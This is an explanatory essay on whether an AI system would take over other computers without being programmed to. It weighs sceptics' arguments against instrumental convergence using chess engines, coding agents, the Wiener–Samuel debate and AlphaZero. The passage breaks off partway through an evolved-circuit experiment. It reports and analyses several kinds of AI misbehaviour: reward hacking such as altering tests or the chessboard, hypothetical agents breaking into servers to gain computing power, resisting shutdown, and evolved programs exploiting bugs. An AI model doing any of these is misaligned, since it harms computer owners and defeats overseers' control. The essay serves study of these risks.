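# Would an AI system take over other computers without being programmed to?

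## The claim, the reply and the systems they concern

AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether an AI system could take over other people's computers without being programmed to. Taking over a computer, or capturing it, means gaining the power to run one's own code on it without its owner's permission. Criminals routinely do this with software they write for the purpose. The dispute is about whether a system built for some other purpose, such as winning at chess or fixing bugs in a program, might capture computers as a step towards that purpose.

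Sceptics claim that a program that plays a game will never come to control internet-connected devices, and that if some system does, somebody must have built it to do so. They argue that the people who write a chess program limit its search to the positions that legal moves can reach, and that its "goal" of winning is shorthand for how it ranks those positions, so the goal has no meaning anywhere else. On this view, more computing power lets the program look further ahead on the same board, but does not add a computer network to what it can consider. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, concludes that a chess program stepping outside its game is "impossible by definition". The post grants that a chess algorithm with actions beyond the board could well find harmful tactics, but attributes this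 to the builder, because whoever teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

Some sceptics extend the claim to intelligent machines in general. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. They attribute animals' instinct to survive, and some animals' instinct to dominate, to natural selection. AI systems did not go through natural selection, they argue, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. In City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, LeCun said that machines would show human behaviours such as violence or jealousy only if people explicitly built those behaviours into them.

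The reply is that more computing power makes success at a great many tasks more likely, so a system that is good enough at finding ways to reach its goal may find it useful to get more, whatever the goal is. If the system can reach other computers, it could get more computing power by taking them over, even if no programmer specified that step.

An instrumental subgoal is one that a system pursues only because it helps with something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources. A well-known illustration is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's imaginary chess robot, quoted in *Could A Chess Computer Take Over The World?* Versions of the thesis vary widely in strength. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper critical of much research on AI scheming, describes it as the idea that a model can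 best satisfy any objective by gathering power and resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which capability and goal-directedness make such behaviour useful under some conditions. The cautious version allows for many systems that never seek resources, so a single well-behaved chess program is not a counterexample to it.

### Game engines and language-model agents

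People on both sides use "AI" for two kinds of program that work quite differently. A game engine only receives a position in a game and returns a move. A language-model agent receives a task in words and works on it in steps, by running commands, writing code or using websites. It is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text.

Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human player, is typical of the first kind. Another program, usually the one that draws the chessboard on the screen, sends it a position as a line of text and a command to start. The engine tries each of its own moves, then the opponent's replies, and scores every resulting position. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, it looks for the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply, then searches one half-move (one player's turn) deeper,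 and so on. In the worked example in Lucidar's *How to use Stockfish in command line*, the engine examines 977 positions over ten such rounds in two milliseconds and prints "bestmove e2e4", which means moving the pawn in front of the king two squares forward. It then waits for the next position.

Codex, a programming agent from the AI company OpenAI, belongs to the second kind. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) gives the example of a user who asks it to add a diagram to a project's README file, a text file that introduces the software. An ordinary program, the harness, puts this request into a longer text that also lists the available tools, the current folder and the agent's permissions, and sends it all to the language model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here, the output might be a request to run the command "cat README.md",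 which displays the file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, whose next output can be a request to edit the file. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user with no further tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

Both programs take in and put out symbols, but they differ in what happens to the output. An action space is the set of a system's possible outputs that have any effect. For a chess engine, it consists of the legal moves, of which there are 20 at the start of a game. Stockfish also prints scores and expected lines of play, which a person may read, but only the move changes anything on the board. An agent's command can change whatever the computer lets the agent's user account change. It can delete a folder, install a program or open a connection to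 another machine, unless something blocks it. A person can combine the two, because an agent with a command line can run Stockfish as a tool. The combined system has the agent's action space and the engine's skill at chess.

### Computing resources

Computing resources are processor time, memory, storage and network access, whether on one's own machines or someone else's. Chess shows why having more of them helps. If an engine considers b moves at every turn and looks d half-moves ahead, it must examine about b^d positions. With 30 moves to a turn, each further half-move multiplies the work by 30, and Stockfish's developers estimate that a full search, even at millions of positions a second, would stall at a depth of eight or perhaps ten. The engine therefore prunes its search by dropping moves that look poor, and it returns to some of them later. At great depths, Stockfish 15.1 considers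 only about 1.5 moves per turn on average. Taken at face value, these figures imply that eight times as much computation adds less than one half-move to a full search, but about five to a pruned one.

Running on more threads greatly improves a chess program's results. (A thread is a stream of instructions that a processor can run alongside others.) *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports a match between Stockfish on eight threads and the same program on one, played at ten seconds a game plus a tenth of a second a move. The eight-thread version won 1,606 games, drew 540 and lost 15, a lead of about 327 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The extra threads help mostly in the way that more thinking time would. When the developers gave the single thread eight times as long to think, it came out 66 points ahead of the eight threads, because splitting a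 search between threads wastes some of the work.

Language-model agents benefit less uniformly from computing resources. Each pass through the loop uses processor time, so with more of it an agent can make more attempts at a problem or run several copies of itself on different parts of it. It can also run more demanding programs, such as a simulation or a long series of tests. The model and these programs may run on different machines. In the ordinary use of Codex that Bolin describes, the model runs on OpenAI's servers while its commands run on the user's computer. Extra processors on the user's computer would therefore speed up a simulation but not the model.

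A program ordinarily gets its computing resources from its operator, the person or company that runs it. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the chess program starts with one thread and 16 mebibytes of memory for storing positions, and it uses these settings until someone changes them. Version 17.1 removed an earlier limit of 1,024 threads, according to its release notes, so users can now assign as many as their hardware supports. Operators also supply the resources for larger projects. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, wrote in March 2016 on the blog of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that much of the strength of AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, came from Google's engineers and its "vast server farms". DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games for AlphaZero, a later program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game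 shogi. Organisations without server farms rent machines from a cloud provider, usually by the hour, and an AI agent's operator may do the same.

### Reinforcement learning, reward hacking and sandboxes

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* (Mind Matters, 2021) quotes Joshua Sokol of Quanta Magazine on how AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go. The program started with the rules and completely random moves, played against itself, and adjusted after each game to what had led to a win. Developers train language models in a similar way, for example by rewarding code that passes tests.

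Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. A model rewarded when tests pass might alter the tests instead of fixing the faulty code. People also apply the term to models that have finished training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for models that game tests of their performance, and some would extend it to agents that occasionally altered the board when told to beat the chess engine Stockfish.

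A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to limit what a program can affect. When OpenAI hosts an agent's workspace, the model proposes commands and OpenAI's platform runs them in an isolated environment with restricted network access. A sandbox doesn't necessarily cover everything an agent can use. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies to the tool that runs commands, while tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

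### Capability, propensity and motive

The question of whether an AI system would take over other computers contains three questions: whether it can, whether it would try without being told to, and whether it would do so to gain computing power.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Capability depends on the circumstances, so *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated test. An agent that cannot break into a server in an hour with three tools may manage it in a day with ten. If someone orders an agent to break into a server and it succeeds, the result is evidence of capability but does not show what the agent would do unasked. If an agent, unprompted, tries a password it has found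 and fails to get in, it has shown some propensity but very little capability.

Systems with similar capabilities can have different propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and answering without the necessary knowledge, and found that such systems performed differently in ways that their propensities predicted. Propensities also depend on instructions. Romero and colleagues' method for placing a model on a scale from −3 to +3 involves moving it along that scale by changing its standing instructions. Researchers would therefore have to measure a propensity to capture computers for a model together with its prompt and tools, because a figure for the model alone would not mean much.

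*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "propensity" to cover both "how often and why" a system uses a dangerous capability. This dispute requires treating the "why" separately, as motive, because the reply to the sceptics includes a specific prediction about it, that the system will want the machine for its computing power. A system could also break into a machine for a file of test answers, a password, or an internet connection that its own sandbox lacks. If it broke in for the file without having been built to, that would be a counterexample to the sceptics' claim but not an example of what the reply predicts. Conversely, an agent that starts using idle processors on its operator's own network that nobody assigned to it is seeking computing power, but may not have captured any machine.

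A system's motive for taking over a computer can mean how that computer served the system's task, which does not require the system to have desires. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* warns against reading intent or drives into a model's output, because several incompatible accounts of the model's internal workings can fit the same behaviour. Investigators can partly check how the computer served the task, since a system that fills a server's processors with its own calculations leaves different traces from one that copies a file and disconnects. After a real incident, such as the 2026 intrusion into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they can look for those traces without first settling whether the system wanted anything.

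## What it means for a behaviour to be explicitly programmed

Some sceptics say that an AI system will take over other computers only if somebody programs it to. They may mean that a person has to write the behaviour out in code, or only that the behaviour must come from something people did to the system. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer engineer Arthur Samuel argued over a similar claim in the journal Science in 1960. Their dispute grew out of programs that learned to play checkers (draughts), including Samuel's, which was the best documented.

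### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Like Stockfish, Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached and assumed that the opponent would make the best reply. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes the score as a sum, which in outline is:

cP + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

P is the program's advantage in pieces, and Samuel fixed its weight, c. Each t measures another feature of the position. The program chose these 16 features from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied and set their weights, the w's, itself.

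It learned the weights by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its score for an earlier position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. After 28 games, the program was approaching the standard of "a better-than-average player". Samuel reported that a computer could learn to outplay the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of play.

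Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used learning programs of this kind to argue against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given enough time, but worried that the machine might finish its task first. A learning program plays moves that its author did not foresee and changes the weights it uses to choose them, so the author loses track of what many of its operations are for. Wiener concluded that such programs escape their makers' "completely effective control", and that people might not foresee harm outside the game in time to prevent it.

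Wiener gave two examples of such harm. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine learns strategy from war games, and if the rules for winning those games differ from what the country wants, it may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener advised checking, before starting such a machine, that its purpose is what people actually want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

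Wiener's evidence from checkers doesn't fully support his conclusion. The program's surprising moves were all legal checkers moves, and Samuel could return the program to an earlier state by hand, so he had lost only the ability to foresee its play. The factory and the military machine are imaginary, and both do their damage with equipment their owners gave them, so neither is an example of a machine taking control of equipment it wasn't given.

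Samuel replied in Science that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces parts of the reply. He wrote there that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". A machine's apparent intentions, he wrote, are either those its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He added that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

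Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than this suggests, since both thought that a machine's purposes come from people. Samuel found this reassuring, but Wiener did not. Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own, and goes wrong because it keeps to the purpose its owner gave it. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes an article that Wiener drafted for The New York Times in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask".

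Samuel's own program makes it hard to take "nothing comes out which has not been put in" literally. Samuel supplied a list of features and a method of learning, but he did not know the features' correct signs and weights, and the program found values for them. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed. The paper also contains good evidence for his view, because the program's learning always served the goal he had fixed. If he reversed the sign of the piece term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and any learning could then only make it better at giving pieces away.

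By 1962 the statistician I. J. Good thought it was becoming outdated to say that a computer "will do only what it is programmed to do" unless it goes wrong. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls this as a cliché from early computing conferences. He thought it had been useful for explaining the computers of the time to newcomers. Those computers went wrong very often, but they never did anything intelligent as a result. But newer computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that a triangle AOB with equal sides OA and OB has equal angles at A and B. The proof compares the triangle with itself, read in the opposite order as BOA. The two readings match in two sides and the angle between them, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at A and B are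 equal.

### Six sources of a behaviour

"Programmed" is ambiguous because a behaviour can come from at least six sources. For each source, the table gives one example from the checkers program, as Samuel describes it, and one imaginary example in which a language-model agent starts a job on a second computer.

| Source of the behaviour | Checkers program | Agent that starts a job on a second computer |
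|---|---|---|
| Written in code | It values a king at one and a half ordinary pieces | The agent's harness contains a line that sends all long jobs there |
| Requested in an instruction | It starts from a checkers puzzle that the operator has set up | The user asks the agent to run the job there |
| Rewarded in training | It gives more weight to features that have gone with good results | During training, jobs on a second computer finished sooner and earned higher scores |
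| Copied from training data | It imitates the way masters open a game | The model's training text included many scripts that log in to a second computer before a long job |
| Worked out as a means to an assigned goal | It gives up three pieces for two kings because this improves its position | The job is due at noon and would take two days on the first computer |
| Produced by a fault | A programming error stops Beta from taking over Alpha's weights | A mistyped address sends the job to the wrong computer |

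A behaviour is explicitly programmed when a person deliberately specifies it in code. Only the first row fits this definition. The word "deliberately" matters because many faults are also in the code. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, mentions a programming error that destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once on 11 September 1971, though nobody had meant the program to do that.

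Instructions are harder to distinguish from programs than they were in 1960. Good wondered whether people would ever be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language, and users of language-model agents now do something very similar. But their requests usually state the result and leave the agent to choose the steps, which a traditional program would set out. A user who types "make the tests pass" has not said whether the agent may install software or rewrite the tests to do so.

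When a system is trained by reward, its designers choose what earns a high score, and training finds behaviour that earns it. The designers may not know why the behaviour works. Good suggested saying a machine has made a "judgement" when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision, and he expected reinforcement to produce such judgements. The designers may also find that they have rewarded something they did not want, as in reward hacking or Wiener's war games.

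A program can learn to copy behaviour without being instructed to copy it. One version of Samuel's checkers program learned by storing positions and their scores. It played its own games and followed many recorded ones. Samuel deliberately gave a recorded move no credit for being a master's choice, but the program still "soon learned to imitate master play" in the opening.

A single behaviour can have several causes. A model may learn to log in to a second computer from its training text, keep the habit because training rewarded it, and then use it because a job is late. It may not be useful to single out one of these as the cause of the login. It is still useful to know that nobody wrote or requested the behaviour, because that means reading the code and instructions beforehand would not have revealed it.

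### What the sceptics' claim says on each reading

On the narrow reading, a system takes over other computers only if somebody has written code for doing so. This is plausible for conventional software. A chess program with no routine for opening a network connection will not open one, however well it plays, because it only searches the legal moves and returns one of them.

The narrow reading fits language-model agents badly, even on ordinary tasks. In Bolin's README example, no programmer had written a rule linking the user's request for a diagram to the command that displays the file. Programmers write no specific code for most of what such an agent does, so the lack of a routine for taking over computers is little evidence about whether the agent would try to do it. LeCun's statement about violence and jealousy seems to use the narrow reading, and applying it to systems that get most of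 their behaviour from training would take further argument.

On the broad reading, "programmed" covers all six sources. Suppose an agent whose user wants a faster simulation breaks into a neighbouring company's server. On this reading it was programmed to do so, because the user supplied the goal and the developers supplied the training. Leaving the server alone would also have been programmed. Almost nothing could then count as a counterexample to the claim, but the claim gives the company no reason to expect that its server will be left alone. It still rules out a machine whose aims do not come from its code, instructions, training or assigned goals, which is roughly what Samuel called magic. The argument about computing power as an instrumental subgoal does not assume such a machine, because it starts from a goal that people have assigned.

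An argument can seem convincing by changing from one reading to the other halfway through:

1. A computer does only what people have programmed it to do.
2. Nobody has programmed this agent to capture other computers.
3. So it will not capture other computers.

The first step is true of a language-model agent only if "programmed" is meant broadly, but the second is easy to establish only if the word is meant narrowly, by checking that nobody wrote or requested the behaviour. If the word is meant broadly in both steps, establishing the second would require knowing everything that training, imitation, the assigned goal and possible faults might lead the agent to do, which is what is in dispute.

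Samuel used both meanings. An often quoted definition credited to Samuel (1959) describes machine learning as giving computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". In his checkers paper, he hoped that learning would remove much of the need to spell out methods in "minute and exact detail". By that standard, nobody had programmed the weights his program learned. But in his reply to Wiener a year later, he counted everything that follows from a programmer's rules as put in by the programmer.

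A sceptic could also take the intermediate position that somebody must have either written the behaviour or asked for it. This claim can be tested, since a capture that came from reward, imitation or the pursuit of an assigned goal would refute it. Samuel made an exception for faults, and the conference cliché includes one too. That exception is reasonable for a mistyped address, but a sceptic who counts every unwanted result of training as a malfunction is again making a claim that nothing could refute.

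### Whether "subsidiary intentions" include seeking resources

Samuel's subsidiary intentions are close to what people now call instrumental subgoals. Suppose a programmer gives a system the goal of finishing a calculation by Friday, and has it derive further goals by choosing whichever available action makes finishing on time most likely. If the calculation is running too slowly and the system can start programs on another computer, then using that computer is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it follows from the programmer's goal by the programmer's rule. Nothing in the goal or the rule depends on who owns the other computer. A programmer who wants the system to respect ownership has to include that in one of them.

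So Samuel's account allows for a machine that seeks computing power even though it has no will and no one has mentioned computing power to it. This does not show that real systems derive such a goal. Whether they do depends on the task, what the system can do, and whether more computing power would help.

The checkers program could not have derived it. The program searched only legal moves, and it could learn only by adjusting and exchanging features from Samuel's list, which described positions on the board. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features, but he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

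How well Samuel's program played depended heavily on computing resources, though. The version that stored positions had kept about 53,000 of them, and Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many to improve its middle game significantly. Gathering them would have taken too much machine time. He also got more out of the computer he had by having the program reuse stored scores. When a three-move search ended at a stored position, that position's score already took account of three further moves, so the program in effect looked six moves ahead. In each case Samuel saw that more time or memory would help and decided what to do about it. The program used the resources he gave it and had no way to represent getting more.

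Samuel's phrase "following rules specified by the programmer" is hard to apply to a language-model agent. The agent breaks a goal into steps, but how it chooses them comes mostly from training, not from rules that somebody wrote down. If the phrase covers only written rules, Samuel's account does not describe such an agent, and we can't use it to infer what the agent will do. If the phrase also covers whatever a programmer's training procedure produces, the account does describe the agent, but the rules may include some that lead to seeking resources. His requirement that someone must first instruct a machine "how to proceed" raises the same difficulty, because a user who gives an agent a task and a deadline has usually said very little about how to do the task.

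### Responsibility and prediction

Some defend the sceptics' claim by saying that people remain responsible for whatever they set in motion. The Utrecht blog post makes this argument about the armed drone that learns chess. Samuel (1981) made it too, in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings", and he endorsed Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of machines are merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. He held this position even though he expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them.

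This may well be right about responsibility, but it does not establish what a system will do. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory chose the goal and started the machinery, so he has only himself to blame, but he still goes bankrupt because he notices the problem too late. Conversely, anyone can predict what a pocket calculator will show for seven times eight without having helped design it.

Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into a university's server to finish a simulation on time. A court might hold the company fully liable, and most people would probably agree. To estimate beforehand how likely the break-in was, the university would have needed to know what the agent could do, what it tended to do when short of time, and what obstacles it faced. The verdict would not have helped with that estimate.

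Responsibility and prediction affect each other. People usually blame a builder more for harm the builder could have foreseen, so assigning blame may involve judging how predictable the harm was. Builders who expect to pay for damage also have a reason to test their systems and restrict what those systems can access, which may make damage less likely. But this works by changing what the builders do, and it doesn't support the idea that a system can do only what its builders had in mind.

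Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the opposite mistake, which is to treat a system that nobody understands as one that nobody is responsible for. He quoted Wiener's warning about understanding coming too late, and thought it had already come true of the large systems that governments and armed forces relied on. Teams had patched these systems together over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. As a result, decisions rested on rules that no one knew explicitly, and responsibility had "altogether evaporated". Weizenbaum insisted that computer scientists are nonetheless as responsible for their actions as anyone else.

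His examples also show that writing a behaviour in code does not make it predictable. He contrasted these patchworks with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics based on explicit theories. A user who doubted one of Mathlab's results could look for a programming error or dispute the theory behind it, but the patchworks had no such theory.

Wiener also held people responsible. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said there was a definite danger of computers getting the upper hand if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and he called that danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He thought some people were so taken in by the word "machine" that they did not realise what machines could and could not do.

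## Why a game engine stays inside its game, and when search does not

AlphaZero is a better test of the sceptics' claim than Samuel's checkers program, because Samuel chose which features of a position his program could use. DeepMind gave AlphaZero no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, so nearly all of its play comes from training. Yet it can only make moves. That limit comes from what its outputs are and how it compares them, and has little to do with whether anybody programmed its behaviour.

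### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and a search that tries out lines of play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The network returns p, a probability for every move, and v, a single number that forecasts the result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

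The engine receives the position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8. Most mark where each kind of piece stands now and where it stood in the previous seven positions. The rest hold details such as castling rights and the number of moves so far.

The network's output has a similar form. For each of the 64 squares from which a player might pick up a piece, the network has 73 outputs. Of these, 56 stand for moves in a straight line (eight directions, one to seven squares), eight for knight's moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. That makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 encoded moves, but most can never be legal, usually because they would move a piece off the edge of the board. Counted over all 64 squares, a queen alone on the board has 1,456 moves and a knight has 336. The special pawn promotions add 66, for a total of 1,858 moves that could ever happen. AlphaZero sets the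 probability of every move that is illegal in the current position to zero, which leaves 20 moves at the start of a game, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Go needs fewer codes, 362, because a player can only place a stone on one of the 19 × 19 points or pass. Shogi, where players can put captured pieces back on the board, needs 11,259.

The search then builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet evaluated. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position, and the search includes the result in the average for each move that led there. If three simulations begin with the same knight move and end in positions worth 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2,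 the knight move has an average of 0.2. If a fourth simulation finds a strong reply that leads to a position worth −0.6, the average drops to zero, and later simulations try other moves more often.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. It then picked a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of simulations that had begun with it. In matches, it played the move with the most simulations.

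The search uses the rules of chess to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Every branch of the tree is therefore a sequence of legal moves, and every value is a forecast of a chess result. The same is true of training. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, and training adjusted θ to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

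The first term penalises a value v that is far from the actual result, z. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The third keeps the adjustable numbers small. Nothing in the formula depends on what happens on the computer outside the game.

### Why an engine never considers getting another computer

More computing power would help AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues found that its rating rose with thinking time, and faster than Stockfish's did. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, in which each program had a minute per move. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while Stockfish had 64 threads and a gigabyte of memory for storing positions. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to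 the promising ones.

AlphaZero could choose to get more chips only if its search compared getting another computer with chess moves, such as moving a knight. None of its 4,672 move codes stands for getting another computer, and the rules of chess give no position that would follow from it, so the network has nothing to evaluate. The option is therefore absent from the search, rather than considered and rejected.

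Stockfish's users set how many threads and how much memory the chess engine can use. Its FAQ advises them to assign all the threads their machine has, perhaps leaving one or two free for other tasks. For games of about a minute a side, it recommends 64 mebibytes of memory on one thread and 512 on eight. Users can also restrict which moves the engine considers. According to the *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006), the standard for messages between an engine and the program that displays the board, including "searchmoves e2e4 d2d4" in the command that starts a search limits the engine to those two pawn moves.

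According to Debian's manual page *STOCKFISH(6)*, an older version of Stockfish tries to detect how many processors the computer has and sets its number of threads to match. A programmer wrote this rule, so it is explicit programming in the narrow sense, even though it looks a little like a program taking computing power on its own. The rule does not involve the search for a good move, and it applies only to the computer on which the user has started the program.

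Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it cannot play chess once it is off. The reasoning is sound for a machine that can represent being turned off and can act to prevent it. Stockfish and AlphaZero can do neither, so we cannot use his argument to predict what a chess engine will do. Omohundro writes about chess robots, which might be able to do both.

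The limits on what an engine can do also explain its harmlessness better than any limit on what it wants. Toby Walsh reassured readers of CSIRO's blog in 2016 that AlphaGo has "no desires other than to play Go". That doesn't answer Omohundro, whose argument starts with a machine that has a single desire like this one. Walsh was still right about AlphaGo, because the program can place stones on a board but can't act on anything else.

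A larger computer does not change this. Walsh recounts how the developers of Chinook, a checkers program, used a network of computers in 2007 to explore the game's 500 billion billion possible positions. They proved that a machine could play perfectly and never lose, but even a calculation of this size produced only a result about checkers.

AlphaZero's ability to learn several games doesn't matter here either, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and people supplied the rules and move codes each time. The copy that plays chess cannot play Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong, but that generality belongs to the learning method.

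### The search-space argument

The Utrecht blog post builds a general argument on facts like these. It comes from REINS (Responsible Intelligent Systems), a project funded by the European Research Council. The post is in the first person, and its author is probably Jan Broersen, who led the project. Utrecht University lists him as professor of logical methods in artificial intelligence. The project as a whole took the same position. In its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, the REINS team wrote that warnings about AI taking over "have no ground". They thought the real danger was that people overestimate AI and so give it responsibilities it cannot handle.

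The post's argument has four steps:

1. People define the space that an algorithm searches. For a chess program, they define it to be the game of chess.
2. An algorithm's goals have meaning only within the space for which people defined them.
3. Getting more computing power and harming the opponent are not part of the game of chess.
4. So a chess program cannot pursue them as ways of winning, however much computing power it has.

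The author doubts that algorithms have goals and thinks that only their designers do. For the sake of argument, though, he or she adopts what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had goals because the description is useful.

The author then considers an algorithm whose search space includes actions beyond the board, and replies that introducing one is "begging the question", or assuming the conclusion.

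The conclusion is right for AlphaZero and Stockfish. But the author extends it much further, writing that it makes no difference whether a program uses symbolic rules, neural networks or evolutionary techniques. Evolved programs and circuits are therefore a fair test of the argument, and researchers have often seen them exploit things outside the problem they were supposed to solve.

### Searches that left the intended problem

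An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate solutions, scores each one and makes the next generation from altered copies of the best. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes about unexpected results, mostly from researchers who saw them first-hand. The team chose these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes are good evidence that such results happen but don't show how often.

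In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board. Most students entered ordinary search programs. One entry was a neural network that took the board as input and gave the coordinates of its move as output. It was produced by an evolutionary process that selected networks that won. Its output units used an exponential function, so modest numbers inside the network could become huge coordinates. For example, e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and e²⁰ is about 485 million.

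Evolution soon favored a very distant first move, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant stone, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Storing a board a million squares wide and a million high, at one byte per square, would take a terabyte of memory, many thousands of times what a personal computer had in 1997.

These moves don't seem to break any rule on an infinite board, though Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent". The network only named a square. The move affected the opponent's memory because the opponent's own program set aside more memory whenever a stone landed outside the stored board. The students who wrote those programs presumably thought of the coordinates as positions in a game and didn't consider that they could also make the program allocate memory.

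The second case is better documented. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play old Atari video games, including Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. The network received images of the screen and chose joystick movements. The researchers optimised only the points that the game awarded. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, let each copy play, and moved the original towards a weighted average of the 50 that scored highest.

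One of the resulting players gave up on finishing the first level. Instead, it waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to earn back the lost life, so the player could do the same thing over and over. (Lehman and colleagues retell this a little differently, and write that the game failed to count the jump as a lost life.)

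Another player found a previously unknown bug. It completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the player collected close to a million points before time ran out. The previous best score was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. They add that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

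Every action in both cases was an ordinary joystick movement. The channel was a connection in the game's program between certain sequences of movements and the score. The designers meant the score to measure progress through the levels, but after such a sequence it no longer measured that progress.

In the third case, the search picked up something from outside its equipment altogether. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt by Layzell to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Conventional oscillators use a capacitor for timing, but Layzell wanted to do without one. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors in different ways by opening and closing electronic switches, and equipment measured how each real circuit behaved. As long as the frequency was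 above 60 cycles a second, the score was:

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, since it equals one only if the lowest and highest frequencies measured are the same. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. If the frequency was 60 cycles or below, the circuit's score was just a.

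Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so early trials that rewarded only proper oscillation gave evolution nothing to build on. As a compromise, Layzell rewarded strong output even if it was just noise.

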